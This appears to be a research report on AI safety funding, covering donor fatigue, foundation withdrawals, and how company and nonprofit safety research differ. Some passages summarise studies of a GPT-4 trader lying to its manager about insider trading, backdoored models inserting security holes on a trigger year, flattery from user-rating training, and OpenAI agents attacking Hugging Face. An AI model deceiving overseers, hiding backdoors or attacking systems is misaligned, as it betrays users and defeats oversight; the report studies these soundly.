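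Slovic's explanation is that people pay more attention to one person and can picture that person's situation more easily, and that this picture produces feelings that lead them to help. But *The elusive power of the individual victim*, which sets out this theory, found no difference between charitable appeals about one victim and appeals about many. The effect may be weaker than the best-known experiments suggest, or may depend on details of the appeal.

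If compassion fade does affect AI safety, raising the estimated death toll of a catastrophe from one billion to eight billion would bring in little extra money. Compassion fade probably matters less for the largest donors, who have advisers to do the arithmetic, though it can still affect them. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Cari Tuna, who funds Coefficient Giving with her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, recalls that global health felt "very tangible" to her. She was glad that colleagues worked on AI safety but didn't fully share their sense of urgency. She and Moskovitz began funding it in 2015, and after years of watching AI improve she came to feel the urgency too, which is the opposite of fatigue. But she is only one donor, and people who lost interest in AI safety are much less likely to give interviews about it.

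Economists have studied whether people have a fixed amount of generosity that one appeal can use up. Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2022), in *Lift and Shift*, followed donations to many charities before and after major fundraising appeals. The charity that made an appeal didn't receive less afterwards, as would be expected if the appeal had only led donors to give sooner, so the extra money was a real gain.

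Other charities also received more around the time of the appeal, but less later on, so the appeal changed when people gave to them, not how much. A person who usually supports a cancer charity in December might give during the week of an earthquake appeal instead. Scharf and her colleagues explain the pattern with a model of "warm glow", the satisfaction people get from the act of giving. The pattern is possible only if the warm glow from one gift can partly replace that from another, made at a different time or to a different charity.

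A charity's income can therefore dip after another organisation's appeal even if the charity hasn't lost any donors. Sarah Smith, one of the economists, advises organisations to keep up their own fundraising, according to the American Economic Association (2022). A charity that thought its donors were exhausted would do nearly the opposite.

Deryugina and Marx (2020), in *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, used American tax data to study giving after deadly tornadoes. They looked at postal areas in the same state as a tornado but more than 20 miles from its path, where people would have heard about the deaths but mostly escaped the damage. Together, households in those areas gave about $2 million more for each person killed.

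Charities based in those areas did not lose donations as a result. In an earlier version of their paper, Deryugina and Marx ruled out a loss of more than 16 cents for each extra dollar given. In that version they estimated the increase at just over $1 million per death, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. More deaths brought in more money, which is evidence against extreme numbing. But an average per death can't show whether the fiftieth death moved people as much as the first.

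Some giving does replace other giving. In *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?*, Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues found that in the six weeks after a disaster abroad, donations to the American Red Cross rose by 34.9 percent and political donations fell by 18.8 percent. The tornado study couldn't have found this, because Americans can't deduct political donations from their taxes and so don't report them as charity. AI safety donors who give heavily to candidates may give less to research.

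Together these studies make it unlikely that people have a fixed amount of generosity, at least for charity, but they don't directly test whether repeated requests wear donors out. Tornadoes are sudden, and people who give after one don't expect the same request every month. AI safety organisations ask a fairly small group of people to pay, year after year, to prevent something that hasn't happened. The tornado data also come from ordinary tax filers, and Illinois News Bureau quotes Deryugina as saying that she and Marx couldn't break the results down by income, so the results don't show how billionaires respond to repeated funding proposals.

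### How FTX's collapse affected other donors

The FTX Future Fund is the clearest case of a donor stopping because the money was gone. When Sam Bankman-Fried's business failed in November 2022, the fund stopped giving to every cause at once, regardless of how good the projects were. The loss of his fortune is enough to explain this without donor fatigue.

FTX's collapse also made giving more burdensome for donors who still had money. Bankman-Fried, a leading supporter of effective altruism, was later sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud. According to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, the movement's reputation suffered, although its ideas are now regaining popularity among technology workers. With FTX gone, Moskovitz and Tuna were again by far the largest donors to many of the same causes, so they faced more requests and got more of the blame.

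In online comments in 2024, Moskovitz wrote that while FTX was giving, it had felt as if the field was finally getting several large funders. He hadn't thought two were enough, but he had expected more to follow. After FTX collapsed, that no longer felt true. He became "quite fixated" on finding other donors.

Smaller losses of donors' wealth can be harder to spot. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) notes that donors with cryptocurrency have given generously to MIRI in boom years, and that a fall in crypto prices in late 2025 may have reduced their gifts. The fundraiser was still MIRI's largest ever. If it had gone badly, an observer who didn't know about crypto prices could easily have blamed donor fatigue.

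### Why Good Ventures withdrew from some areas

Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, has no staff of its own and gives mainly through Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy in 2024. That year Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of areas and, by default, stop expanding into new causes. The cuts came to less than 5 percent of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one programme. The foundation expected its total giving in the remaining areas to keep growing.

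These details rule out a loss of wealth. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* adds that the foundation was approaching the level of spending needed to give away the couple's fortune in their lifetimes. General weariness doesn't fit well either, because a donor tired of giving would be unlikely to plan to give more.

Good Ventures said that its leaders were "stretched too thin" and that each new area took them a lot of time and energy. The areas it left included the welfare of insects and of "digital minds", meaning AI systems that might have experiences. Neither area cost much, as we would expect if the leaders were short of attention rather than money.

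Moskovitz gave more personal reasons. He expected to have to explain and defend whatever he paid for, and he found this harder when he wasn't convinced of a project's value. He had thought about the arguments on insect welfare for a long time but hadn't concluded that money would do more good there than for chickens or pigs. He had put his doubts aside while the foundation was expanding: "I deferred for a really long time, until it became too much." He also mentioned anxiety about retaliation for the couple's political work, though he was willing to accept this.

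Some critics suspected that "limited capacity" was a polite way of saying that Moskovitz feared for his reputation. He accepted that reputation was part of it. Research on digital minds, for example, could make people think that AI safety was about conscious machines, as in the *Terminator* films. But he objected to treating reputation as the whole explanation, saying that he felt responsible for what his money did and didn't want to discover that he had funded a platform for someone he loathed.

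Moskovitz said he had once proposed solving this by giving the money to somebody else to distribute, but his team told him it was naive to think that critics would accept the excuse. He gave an example from San Francisco, where many people disliked him for supporting a controversial district attorney, Chesa Boudin. Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin, but in 2019 he had funded a group for unrelated work, and the group later supported Boudin.

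His account does describe something close to fatigue. He was tired of the grants themselves and of arguing with people who wanted to change the foundation's boundaries, some of whom sent him private messages. Repeated arguments with applicants are similar to repeated appeals. But that kind of fatigue should have led him to avoid these people, and two years later he was funding some of them.

Moskovitz gave $10 million to MIRI in 2026, in addition to his $29 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round that year. Manifund also lists a tentative commitment from him of about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, with $10 million over the first year if it goes well. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Commons, had been one of the sharpest critics of the 2024 withdrawal. By October 2025, Good Ventures had also become open to funding work on digital minds again.

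These gifts total about $44 million, which is small compared with Coefficient's budget, but they are still good evidence that the demands on donors' attention were a large part of the problem. According to *Lightcone Commons*, a funder who brings a trusted evaluator can make a final decision after two or three hours. Getting to know unfamiliar evaluators takes about ten hours, and choosing projects directly takes about 50. Jaan Tallinn is also a major funder of both rounds, so Moskovitz isn't the only person critics can blame.

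The record doesn't show how much each factor mattered. Moskovitz may also have become more worried about AI, as Tuna did, and decided he could accept a few embarrassing grants. If so, he would have returned even without anyone to share the work.

### Why the Long-Term Future Fund closed

The Long-Term Future Fund pooled donations from the public and made small grants, mostly to individuals and new projects. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* counts more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. The fund gave about $5–6 million a year through 2024, according to Manifund, but only $1.2 million in 2025. The number of grants fell from 100–200 a year to 20. In August 2026, its managers announced it would close.

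Donor fatigue doesn't seem to explain this steep fall, because the fund had more money than its managers were willing or able to distribute. It still had about $3.7 million when it closed, roughly three times what it had given away in 2025.

*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains why the fund's managers left. Most of them worked part-time and had other projects that they thought would do more good. When the fund started, few other funders supported AI safety, but several now make many small grants. The post also expresses doubt that full-time grantmaking gives people enough contact with research to recognise good ideas that others have overlooked.

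Some of the problems came from the fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism. The grants that most excited the author often went to individuals, for-profit companies or projects close to politics. These grants created legal work and could damage the Centre's reputation. Over time, the author began to avoid considering some grants because they would cause trouble. The author thinks the Centre was right to be careful but didn't want to keep working that way.

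Demands on managers' time and harm to their reputations can therefore stop a fund even when its donors are happy to continue. The managers found it easier to leave because they believed other funders would cover the area. Donations may have fallen too, since a fund that makes few grants gives people little reason to donate. To find out, a researcher would need data on the fund's yearly income as well as its grants.

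About a quarter of the remaining money is going to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, whose full-time head should reduce the shortage of time. The legal difficulties remain, though the Centre is trying to streamline such grants. By 1 November the new fund hadn't published any grants, so it was too early to tell whether it would be faster.

### Why small donors may hold back

A person with $500 to give may see Coefficient's budget and conclude that AI safety doesn't need the money. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten in 2026 that "the billionaires have most of the obvious things covered". He still listed donations among the ways to help, because some partisan organisations, and especially candidates, can't take certain kinds of institutional money and depend on small donors.

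If readers believe him, small donors should move towards politics instead of giving up altogether. This is a reasonable response to a difference in what large funders can do, but it could leave some good research without money, because "obvious" projects are only part of the field. The open round on grantmaking.ai, for example, left dozens of endorsed projects unfunded. The Transformative AI Fund's announcement argues that people who give on their own tend to find organisations with communications teams, which need an extra dollar least. The fund is asking for donations, so it has an interest in this argument, but the argument is plausible because large funders have probably covered the projects that small donors find most easily.

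MIRI's fundraiser shows why small donors might feel unnecessary. In December 2025 MIRI asked for $6 million and raised $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Moskovitz gave his $10 million. Someone who had given $1,000 in December could reasonably wonder whether it had made any difference.

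But nobody could count on those gifts in December. If everyone had waited for a billionaire, MIRI would also have lost the matching money. Matching counters the belief that others will pay, because the large funder's money arrives only if small donors give first. It works less well if donors suspect the large funder would have given anyway.

Small donors have also lost some familiar ways to give. Longview Philanthropy is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, which had about 2,000 donors, judging by the title of its appeal, *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, explains in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it has removed Longview's fund from its platform and can't extend its favourable view of the Long-Term Future Fund to that fund's successor, which has a different team and scope. People who relied on these recommendations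 now have to trust a new fund or research charities themselves. Some will probably give to another cause instead, which would look like fatigue if one saw only the donation records.

### How much giving depends on AI share prices

Much of the money AI safety organisations hope to receive would come from the AI industry. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated the combined philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees at about $370 billion. An annual payout of 10 percent would be about $37 billion, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

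That sum would be spread across every kind of charity. If 3 percent of it went to AI safety, the field would get about $1.1 billion a year, roughly what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. The real share is unknown and could be higher or lower.

The 10 percent is an assumption too. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5 percent of their assets a year. At that rate, the total would be $18.5 billion. Ransohoff thinks the total could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors paid out faster. Doubled valuations would bring assets to $740 billion, so reaching $100 billion would take a payout of about 13.5 percent.

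Rich people often give away less than they plan to. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted in the Associated Press report, says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". He expects AI donors to move faster, because they think the technology is very promising and very dangerous. Kumar Garg, who runs an organisation that matches donors with scientific projects, warns in the same report that spending this much money well is hard.

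Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees may feel rich but have little cash to donate until the limits on selling their shares end in spring 2027. Anthropic also matches gifts of shares with its own stock, which gives employees a reason to wait and donate shares. A charity could easily mistake this delay for a lack of interest.

Suppose an employee plans to donate 10 percent of a $10 million stock holding each year, which is $1 million at the current price. If the price halves before the employee can sell, the same plan yields $500,000, and the matching stock also loses half its value. The employee could still give $1 million by donating 20 percent, but many people dislike selling shares soon after a fall.

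The same arithmetic applies to the largest pledges. If Anthropic's shares fell to half their listing price, its founders could keep their promise in full by giving $56 billion instead of $112 billion. Ransohoff's figure of $37 billion a year would fall to $18.5 billion, or to about $9 billion if donors also paid out only 5 percent.

Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. Having hundreds of donors would protect a charity against one person's fraud or change of mind, but much less against a fall in the value of the donors' shares if they all hold the same ones.

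The Next Web argues that if AI shares fall, the money for checking AI systems will shrink just as the need for checks grows. Whether the need grows depends on why the shares fall. If a serious accident caused the fall, safety work would become more urgent while its donors became poorer. If shares fell because AI had stopped improving, the danger might fall too. Although owning AI shares creates conflicts of interest, it also makes donors richer when AI advances quickly, which is probably when they most want to pay for safety research.

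A funding crash would hurt research organisations most if it came soon after they expanded. A group that doubles its staff because it expects Anthropic money still has to pay salaries if the money doesn't arrive. Multi-year grants and savings would give it time to adjust. Recent gifts to MIRI roughly tripled its reserves, and it now describes its finances as very strong for the next few years.

### How researchers could measure fatigue

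No published study has measured fatigue among AI safety donors. Existing records mostly show who received money, so researchers can't use them to tell whether a donor stopped giving because they were tired of appeals, had less to give, or chose another cause.

MIRI's fundraiser comes closest to providing the data needed to measure donor fatigue. About 350 people gave $1.8 million before matching. The 155 who had given before supplied 62 percent of the money, an average of about $7,200 each, which was twice as much as the 195 new donors gave. But we can't tell what share of earlier donors gave again without knowing how many MIRI asked, since 155 would be most of 200 but very few of 2,000. MIRI also hadn't run a fundraiser for six years, so its donors had less reason than most to be tired of its appeals.

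A proper study of donor fatigue would follow the same donors for several years, including those who stopped giving. It would record each request they received, each gift they made to any cause, and roughly how their wealth changed. It would also ask what they believed about other funders. Someone who stopped giving to AI safety after 20 appeals but gave more to malaria charities would be a plausible case of fatigue, unlike someone who cut every donation after a market crash.

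A fund could test weariness more directly by randomly choosing half its donors to receive two appeals a year, sending the other half eight, and comparing how many in each group gave again after two or three years. If 40 percent of those who got two appeals gave again, a fund with 1,000 donors in each group would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 34 percent among those who got eight. If MIRI tried this with its 350 donors, the rate would have to fall to about 26 percent for the same chance of detection. The fund should also compare the total raised, because eight appeals might bring in more money even if they drove some donors away.

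The largest donors matter most to the field's budget, but there are too few of them for an experiment. Researchers could instead interview them and their advisers every year about which projects they turned down and why. Asking soon after each decision would be important, because a donor who looks back years later may remember a neater reason than the real one.

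## How does safety research paid for by AI companies differ from research paid for by nonprofits?

The employer affects which questions safety researchers study, which models and data they can use, how much computing power they get, whether they can publish, and what happens to their results. Researchers who lose a nonprofit grant can often do similar work at an AI company, and many people move between the two. Mikita Balesni, for example, helped run a well-known test of deception in AI at a donor-funded group, then joined OpenAI.

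### Testing for deception in two settings

In 2023, Balesni and two colleagues at Apollo Research in London had GPT-4 act as a stock trader in a simulated company and gave it an inside tip. The model traded on the tip, reasoned that it shouldn't admit this, and made up an explanation for its manager. Soon afterwards, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave in secret. One wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 but inserted security holes when told it was 2024. The hidden behavior generally survived the usual safety training. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) discuss both studies in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a survey for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

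Apollo needed donors who thought deception was worth studying, whereas Hubinger needed the support of managers at Anthropic. The subject was a less obvious choice for a company. According to Delaney and colleagues, building a deceptive model on purpose could alarm the public, encourage regulation, and help someone suing the company to show that it knew its products might be unsafe. Anthropic did the research anyway, so commercial incentives don't entirely determine what companies study. Other companies have since taken up related questions. Arb Research lists 2025 papers from Google DeepMind on the difficulty of testing deception detectors and from OpenAI on training models not to scheme.

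The two teams also needed different access. Apollo only had to send text to GPT-4 and read its replies. This kind of test can show that a model will deceive someone in an invented situation, but not how often it deceives real users. A company can look for deception of real users in its own records. It can also test a model before release, change the training, and see whether the deception stops. Outsiders can train a publicly downloadable model to deceive, but their results may not hold for the strongest models.

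Training several large models costs far more than running a stock-trading scenario many times. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that in 2021 Google spent about $1.5 billion on DeepMind, as much as the US government spent on all non-defence academic AI research. Most of DeepMind's money didn't go to safety, and the company's safety researchers have to compete with product teams for chips, so this comparison overstates the gap for safety research.

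Apollo had no product to protect when it published. Companies have more reasons to keep results private, some of them good. Details of a defence can help attackers get around it, and a method that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, in which case publishing it would help competitors. Some researchers don't want to spend weeks writing a paper.

Companies can apply their findings more easily than outside researchers can. Anthropic can change how it trains its next model, whereas Apollo has to persuade a developer or a regulator to act. But companies also adopt outside ideas. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on AI control up to July 2024, when the main work came from Redwood Research, a nonprofit. They predicted that companies would take up the topic if outsiders showed it was promising. By the end of 2025, Arb Research listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind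 among the organisations working on it.

### What companies and universities publish

The broadest comparison is between AI companies and universities. Universities are only a rough substitute for nonprofits, because governments and companies pay for much of their research. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 generative AI papers, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities. The language model sorted each paper into one of eight categories based on its title and abstract.

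Companies concentrated their research on alignment and testing, mostly before release. Universities did much more of the influential work on ethics and bias. However, with credit for joint papers divided by number of authors, safety and reliability made up 16 percent of the companies' generative AI papers and 12 percent of the universities'.

Strauss and colleagues also searched all the papers for words linked to eight high-risk subjects, such as medicine, misinformation and persuasion. They conclude that companies severely neglect these subjects, which appeared in only 4 percent of company papers. But the subjects appeared in 6 percent of university papers, so universities neglected them too. Neither group had a paper on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

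Universities produced more than twice as many papers as companies overall, but only slightly more on factual and coding errors, with 28 papers to the companies' 24. On misinformation, universities produced 53 papers and companies 8. Customers notice when a chatbot gets facts or code wrong and may stop paying for it, while misinformation mostly harms other people.

Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps in company research on commercial incentives and on a philosophy that puts unlikely catastrophes ahead of present harms. If the second explanation is right, nonprofits funded by AI safety donors should have some of the same gaps, because many of those donors share that philosophy. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which analyses 69,290 papers, notes that the leading developers' risk policies define safety more narrowly than the *International AI Safety Report* does, which also covers systemic risks. A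 nonprofit researcher studying deception may therefore have more in common with a researcher at Anthropic than with a university researcher studying bias in hiring.

Company papers also get more attention from other researchers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found a similar advantage across AI research. It also found that industry-funded papers favour other industry-funded papers in their citations, but only by about 2 percent.

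Delaney and colleagues looked more closely at technical work. They found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and considered what a company would gain from each kind of research.

| Research | Papers | What a company gains |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | More helpful products and fewer offensive answers |
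| Interpretability | 19 | Ideas for better models; easier hiring |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | Customers in fields that need high reliability |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Evidence for regulators and the public |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Little, and some remedies could make agents less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | Answers that customers can rely on |
| New, safer designs for AI | 2 | Little in the near future |
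| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Help with privacy law and safety rules |
| Deliberately misaligned test models | 1 | Little, with a risk of bad publicity |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | Agents that work together, though blame for failures is unclear |
| AI control | 0 | A way to use models that might be misaligned |

The four largest categories account for 69 of the 80 papers, and companies have a fairly clear reason to work on all four, with interpretability a partial exception. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its history and values may explain this more than profit does.

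#### What the counts miss

Both studies count only published work, so a zero doesn't mean nobody at a company is studying the subject. Google DeepMind had built a set of tests for cooperation between AI systems, but Delaney's search missed it, partly because the title lacked the right keywords. Strauss and colleagues left out the reports that companies publish with new models. According to Arb Research, OpenAI now puts much of its public safety work in these reports, which are about 60 pages long.

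Unpublished work could also distort the trends. Google DeepMind published far fewer generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023, possibly to keep ideas from competitors or because its researchers were busy with Gemini, its main product. Several universities published fewer papers too, so secrecy may not be the whole explanation.

The categories are also uncertain. Strauss and colleagues had two language models check the papers on testing. The models classified 15 to 35 percent as dealing substantially with systems already in use, and they couldn't classify many others. Delaney and colleagues excluded research on deployed systems, so their count can't show whether companies neglect it. Neither study covers anything after March 2025. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats the finding about company topics without a new count.

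### When safety work also improves the product

Companies have good reason to pay for research that makes a model both safer and more useful, and the benefits reach users quickly. But a company may stop the work when more safety no longer helps sales, or choose the version of a method that sells best.

For example, OpenAI used to rely more on professionals for human feedback on its chatbot's answers, but then gave more weight to one-click ratings from users. This change helped make its 4o model so flattering that critics said it worsened some users' mental illness. The ratings also greatly increased how often people used ChatGPT. In December 2025, with Google catching up, chief executive Sam Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. Altman believed that OpenAI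 had fixed the worst problems with the method. A nonprofit wouldn't have had the same reason to return to user ratings.

It can be hard to tell from test results whether a model has become safer or just more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of presenting progress in capability as progress in safety. To find out which safety tests make this easy, the researchers compared 26 chat models on safety benchmarks and on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning.

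The researchers combined the 12 ordinary tests into one capability score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The score accounted for about 71 percent of that variation. They then calculated the correlation between the models' capability ranking and their ranking on each safety benchmark, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

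| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts; used in research on supervising stronger AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
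| Human Jailbreaks | Resists tricks that people use to get harmful answers | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The average correlation between two ordinary capability tests was about 0.68, so the first four benchmarks in the table were mostly measuring capability. Ren and colleagues found this problem in around half of the safety benchmarks they studied. A company could raise its scores on those benchmarks by training a larger model, without doing any safety research.

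The choice of formula can also create the problem. Suppose one model gives every answer 60 percent confidence and gets 60 percent right, while another gives every answer 90 percent confidence and gets 90 percent right. Both models' confidence matches their accuracy perfectly. A common measure called the Brier score adds the error in a model's confidence to its accuracy times its error rate, so the first model scores 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Lower is better, so the second model's confidence seems much more reliable, although the model is only more accurate. A measure that counts only the confidence error gives both models zero, and in the study its correlation with accuracy was only 0.20.

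A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with models' capability. Users benefit, for example, if larger models repeat fewer misconceptions. But safety researchers can probably do more good by working on problems that greater capability won't fix or will make worse, such as flattery and knowledge of weapons.

The study also doesn't show that companies mislabel research more often than nonprofits do. Ren and colleagues suggest that companies mislabel research for public relations, but also that researchers call ordinary AI work "safety" to win grants, and that people assume anything from a famous safety team is safety research. Safety donors create the incentive to relabel work for grants, and that incentive probably gets stronger as their budgets grow.

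Newer results vary with the test and the models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and safety on misalignment tests among its first 21 models, but only −0.16 once it covered 40. Models of similar capability from different organisations also had different safety scores, which suggests that developers' choices matter. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, more capable models were generally safer. Ren and colleagues' advice to report the correlation for each new benchmark still makes sense, but their 2024 figures may not apply to current models.

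### OpenAI's promise to the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The commitment was unusually specific but smaller than it sounds, because it didn't grow with the company. If OpenAI's computing power increased tenfold, the same amount would be 2 percent of the new total.

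Both of the team's leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year into its planned four years. Leike wrote in a post on X, quoted in Instapundit's *SKYNET SMILES*, that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI hasn't published how much computing power the team received, so outsiders can't check whether the company was on course to keep its promise.

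John Schulman, who took over OpenAI's alignment work, left for Anthropic that August but gave a more favourable account. He said that a lack of support for alignment research wasn't his reason for leaving and that OpenAI's leaders were keen to invest in it, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI продовжує трясти*. Neither account is neutral, since people often say kind things about an employer when they leave, and Leike had just lost an argument with his. Both could still be true, because leaders can believe in alignment research and give scarce chips to a product team with a deadline.

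The head of OpenAI's team for tracking catastrophic risks left the role in July 2024, and the next head left it in spring 2025, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI said it had spread the work across several teams and put an internal committee in charge of governance. This could bring safety staff closer to the people who build the models, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to notice if the work shrinks.

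Nonprofit funding can disappear as suddenly as company funding, as it did for FTX's grantees. But a grant agreement usually states a sum and a period, and the nonprofit can see whether the money has arrived. The Superalignment team had a public promise from OpenAI but no obvious way to enforce it. Its researchers could still leave, and Leike went on to lead a similar team at Anthropic.

### Why OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers

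Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang had all pushed for changes that could slow OpenAI down. Wang had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter from AI company staff, and helped popularise the idea behind it. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood's outside investigation of the Hugging Face hack. Balesni was trying to get companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read.

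In 2025, before either worked at OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that developers should preserve their ability to monitor the reasoning that models write out before answering. By summer 2026, some company staff were discussing new model designs that could reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and Balesni wrote a similar one inside OpenAI.

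On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times, security staff named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked three researchers to show their messages to him on Signal, a private messaging app. Some of the researchers had set these messages to disappear. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later and confirmed the dismissals on 1 October.

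OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that all three had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their contact with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It also said that using Signal wasn't approved but wasn't the only reason for the firings. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a 9 October statement in which the company said its investigation had found more than the researchers' public letter described.

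The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and believe OpenAI used the rules as a pretext. Balesni says he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak says talking to METR was his job and nobody put the reasons for his dismissal in writing. Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she immediately reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI says the access itself wasn't the problem. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

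The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Dismissing three prominent advocates of caution at once looks suspicious, and OpenAI hasn't said what information they mishandled. But a company investigating a real leak would naturally start with staff who had been in touch with the suspected leaker. Korbak had also recently posted on X that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad he was allowed to say so, which suggests the company had tolerated open criticism until then. A written account of the alleged breaches, checked by someone both sides trust, would make the dispute much easier to judge.

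The dismissals can affect research whatever the reason for them. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, to keep its models' reasoning readable, and to honour its promise to bring in outside assessors. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it, so staff will need to see that working with outsiders doesn't damage their careers. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. The agreements are some evidence against the researchers' fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to withdraw from its promise.

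A nonprofit can also dismiss staff, but its researchers usually have fewer company secrets to protect, so they can discuss their work more freely. The dispute at OpenAI was partly about the design of future models, which outsiders may not learn about until a company has built the models.

### What each kind of funding is good for

The case for company research is strongest when the question depends on a new model or on events inside the company. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI's researchers could read the agents' written reasoning and look for the cause, while METR and Redwood had to wait for permission and work under limits. A company can also apply a fix to a product that hundreds of millions of people use. Moving all safety research to nonprofits would make it more independent, but it would also make some of the most useful experiments impossible.

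Nonprofits are better placed to study questions that companies have little reason to answer. Delaney and colleagues said that research on deliberately misaligned test models, interacting AI systems and fundamentally safer designs would likely progress slowly without outside money. They warned that funders should also consider how promising each subject is, since companies may have ignored it for a good reason. Safety evaluations deserve outside funding even though companies already do many of them, because a company has an incentive to design tests that its own model will pass.

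Several experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) questioned the rigour or neutrality of industry research, but the study also stresses the value of companies' data and talent. One interviewee thought that the AI safety community was probably prejudiced against traditional academic research, which would be a weakness in the community's funders and nonprofits.

Nonprofits also depend on the opinions of a few people. A research group that Coefficient Giving's staff find unconvincing has few other places to ask for several million dollars. A company researcher whose manager rejects an idea can take it to a competitor, as Leike did, though probably without the data. Donors can reduce nonprofits' dependence on a few opinions by funding people they disagree with, but they can't give a nonprofit access to an unreleased model unless the developer agrees.

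## How independent is outside research from the companies it studies?

A nonprofit can't pay out profits to owners, but it can still depend on an AI company. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. A for-profit consultancy with no AI companies among its clients could criticise any of them freely. One way to judge a research group's independence is to ask what an AI company could take away from it after an unwelcome result.

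### Four kinds of dependence

Income is the most obvious thing a company could take away from an outside research group. A group that gets half its budget from one developer may have to dismiss staff if the developer stops paying. A group can also depend on a company for access to unreleased models, internal records and employees. Its contract may let the company delay a report or remove parts of it. Its donors, founders or staff may also have a financial interest, such as shares that would lose value if the research damaged the company.

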